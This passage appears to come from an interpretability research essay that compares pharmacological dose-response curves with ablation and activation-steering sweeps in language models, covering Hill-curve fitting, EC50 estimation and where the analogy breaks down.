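|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20.0 | 22.9 |
| 0.5 | 50.0 | 48.9 |
| 0.75 | 69.2 | 68.4 |
| 1 | 80.0 | 82.0 |
| 2 | 94.1 | 107.7 |

Up to full ablation, the curves stay within about 3 points of each other, so ordinary measurement error could hide the difference. Testing a strength of 2 would separate them, but that overshoots the replacement value, which is a different intervention rather than more removal.

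The sweep of the name-movers in GPT-2 Small gave four losses between 0.08 and 0.23, and two very different Hill curves come within 0.004 of all four. One has *n* = 1, an EC50 of 1.48 and an Emax of 0.56. The other has *n* = 0.8, an EC50 of 12 and an Emax of 1.9, more than three times the first. Both EC50s are beyond full ablation. The sweep gives a good estimate of the loss at each tested strength but barely constrains the Hill parameters.

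Drug researchers have the same problem when they test too few doses or too narrow a range. *Integrating PBPK Simulation and In Vitro Pharmacodynamics*, a study of the HIV drug efavirenz, fixed the EC50 in advance because four concentrations were not enough to estimate the EC50, Emax and Hill coefficient reliably. *Median effective dose of intravenous nalmefene for preventing sufentanil-induced cough in children* tested four doses of a drug against coughing during anaesthesia and estimated a Hill coefficient of 2.22, with a 95% interval from 1.08 to 3.96. The estimated dose for 95% of the maximal effect was more than twice the highest dose tested, and its interval covered a 17-fold range. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation under the Emax Model* (2024) explains that in small samples, a best-fitting set of parameters may not exist.

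One remedy is to estimate the dose that produces a fixed effect within the observed range. A mailing-list reply to Gordi credits this approach to a 1998 conference poster by Bachman and Gillespie. It works well for the two curves in the table, which reach a loss of 50 points at strengths of 0.50 and 0.51 even though their EC50s are 0.5 and 0.7. For ablation, a researcher can also report the measured loss at full strength, which doesn't require fitting a curve.

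### The analogy point by point

| Feature | Drugs | Ablation and steering | Does the analogy hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several doses | Needed to see the curve's shape | Needed for the same reason | Yes |
| Location and height | Potency and efficacy | Half-effect dose and largest effect | Yes, if the tested range includes a plateau |
| Side effects | Harm at the same doses | Damage to other tasks at the same strengths | Yes, but competing answers share one total probability |
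| Adding or removing | A drug adds a substance | Steering adds a signal, and ablation removes one | Ablation is closer to an inhibitor or a lesion |
| Sign of the dose | Never negative | Steering coefficients can be negative | No |
| Delivery | Absorption and clearance change the concentration over time | The researcher sets the value directly | Mostly not |
| Units | Milligrams or moles per litre | Coefficients that depend on the vector and model | Not between models |
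| Repetition | Patients vary and change after treatment | The same prompt can receive every dose | No, and the network is easier to study |
| Extreme doses | Toxicity | Internal states outside the natural range | Only loosely |

Side effects are worth measuring in both fields and can vary with dose. In *Stories in Space* (2026), for example, steering a model toward sadness also changed how strongly its activations indicated anger. But some side effects of steering are unavoidable because probabilities sum to one. When one answer's probability rises, the combined probability of the others has to fall, so a drop in a competing answer's probability is not evidence that the vector is unspecific. Measuring side effects on a separate task avoids this problem.

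The difference between adding and removing also affects the horizontal axis. An inhibitor that binds at a single site blocks a share *C* / (*C* + *K*) of its target. When a researcher scales a component's output toward zero, the ablation strength *a* is the share removed, so it corresponds to the share of the target blocked and not to the concentration. Setting the two shares equal gives

*C*/*K* = *a* / (1 − *a*).

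Half ablation then corresponds to a concentration of *K*, 90% ablation to 9*K* and 99% to 99*K*. No finite concentration corresponds to full ablation. A plot of effect against *a* is therefore more like a plot against occupancy than one against concentration, as in the comparison with receptor reserve in the section on name-movers.

This conversion can turn a straight line into an S-shaped curve. If damage rises in proportion to *a*, plotting it against the logarithm of *a* / (1 − *a*) gives a Hill curve with *n* = 1 and a plateau. Under Mechanistic Validity's test for a graded response, the plot against *a* would fail for lack of a plateau, while the logarithmic plot of the same data would pass. Neither axis is more correct, because nothing in the network has a concentration, so a rule that requires a plateau should specify the dose scale.

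Pharmacology has no negative doses. It does have inverse agonists, drugs that push a receptor's activity below its resting level, but each is a separate substance with its own curve. A negative steering coefficient reverses the same vector, which does not necessarily produce the opposite behaviour. Subtracting a vector for joy, for example, may not produce sadness. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues used a coefficient of −200, the tokens that became most likely were unrelated to the steered concept.

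A swallowed drug has to survive digestion, enter the blood and reach its target before the body clears it. A researcher can change a value inside a network immediately, and the change disappears when the intervention stops, apart from its influence on text the model has already generated or processed. Researchers still need to check that they changed the intended component, since code can change the wrong one. The big advantage of a network is that they can repeat a test on it without causing tolerance or leftover effects, which makes it easier to tell graded responses from quantal (all-or-none) ones. Random sampling of the output and small rounding differences still cause some variation between runs.

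Drug curves can also reverse at extreme doses. *Biased cytochrome P450-mediated metabolism via small-molecule ligands binding P450 oxidoreductase* estimated the IC50 of the plant compound dhurrin from the lower concentrations only, because its effect reversed at high ones. Dropping the highest steering coefficients from a fit is a similar choice. But a reversal in an enzyme experiment may point to another binding site or a feedback loop that matters in the living plant, while a reversal in a steered network may show only that the coefficient pushed the network off-distribution.

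### The vocabulary as description

A researcher could accept all of these differences and still defend the borrowed vocabulary by arguing that it describes curves, not mechanisms. Pharmacologists often use it this way too. *Quantification of Enzyme–Inhibitor Pharmacological Actions* uses the Hill coefficient to describe inhibition curves for allosteric enzymes, whose activity changes when a molecule binds away from the active site, while stating that the coefficient provides no information about their mechanism. Other fields with no single receptor to study, including agriculture and environmental science, use the same family of curves, according to *Maximum likelihood estimation under the Emax model*. In the trial of the cough drug, the vertical axis was the share of children who coughed, so researchers could learn which doses helped without counting binding sites.

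The terms "threshold", "plateau", "potency" and "efficacy" are useful because they name features that a reader can find on a plot and distinguish questions that a single ablation score mixes together. "EC50" is also useful if the paper gives the dose scale and says what counts as the full effect. The Hill coefficient is harder to justify for networks. The slope of the log-odds per unit of steering coefficient describes a steering curve at least as well, works for negative doses and does not suggest cooperative binding.

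Using the analogy to explain a result requires more evidence than using it to describe one, because an explanation makes further predictions. Receptor reserve, for example, wrongly predicted the later part of the name-movers' curve. The slope and largest measured effect still describe that curve, even though the drug mechanism does not explain them.
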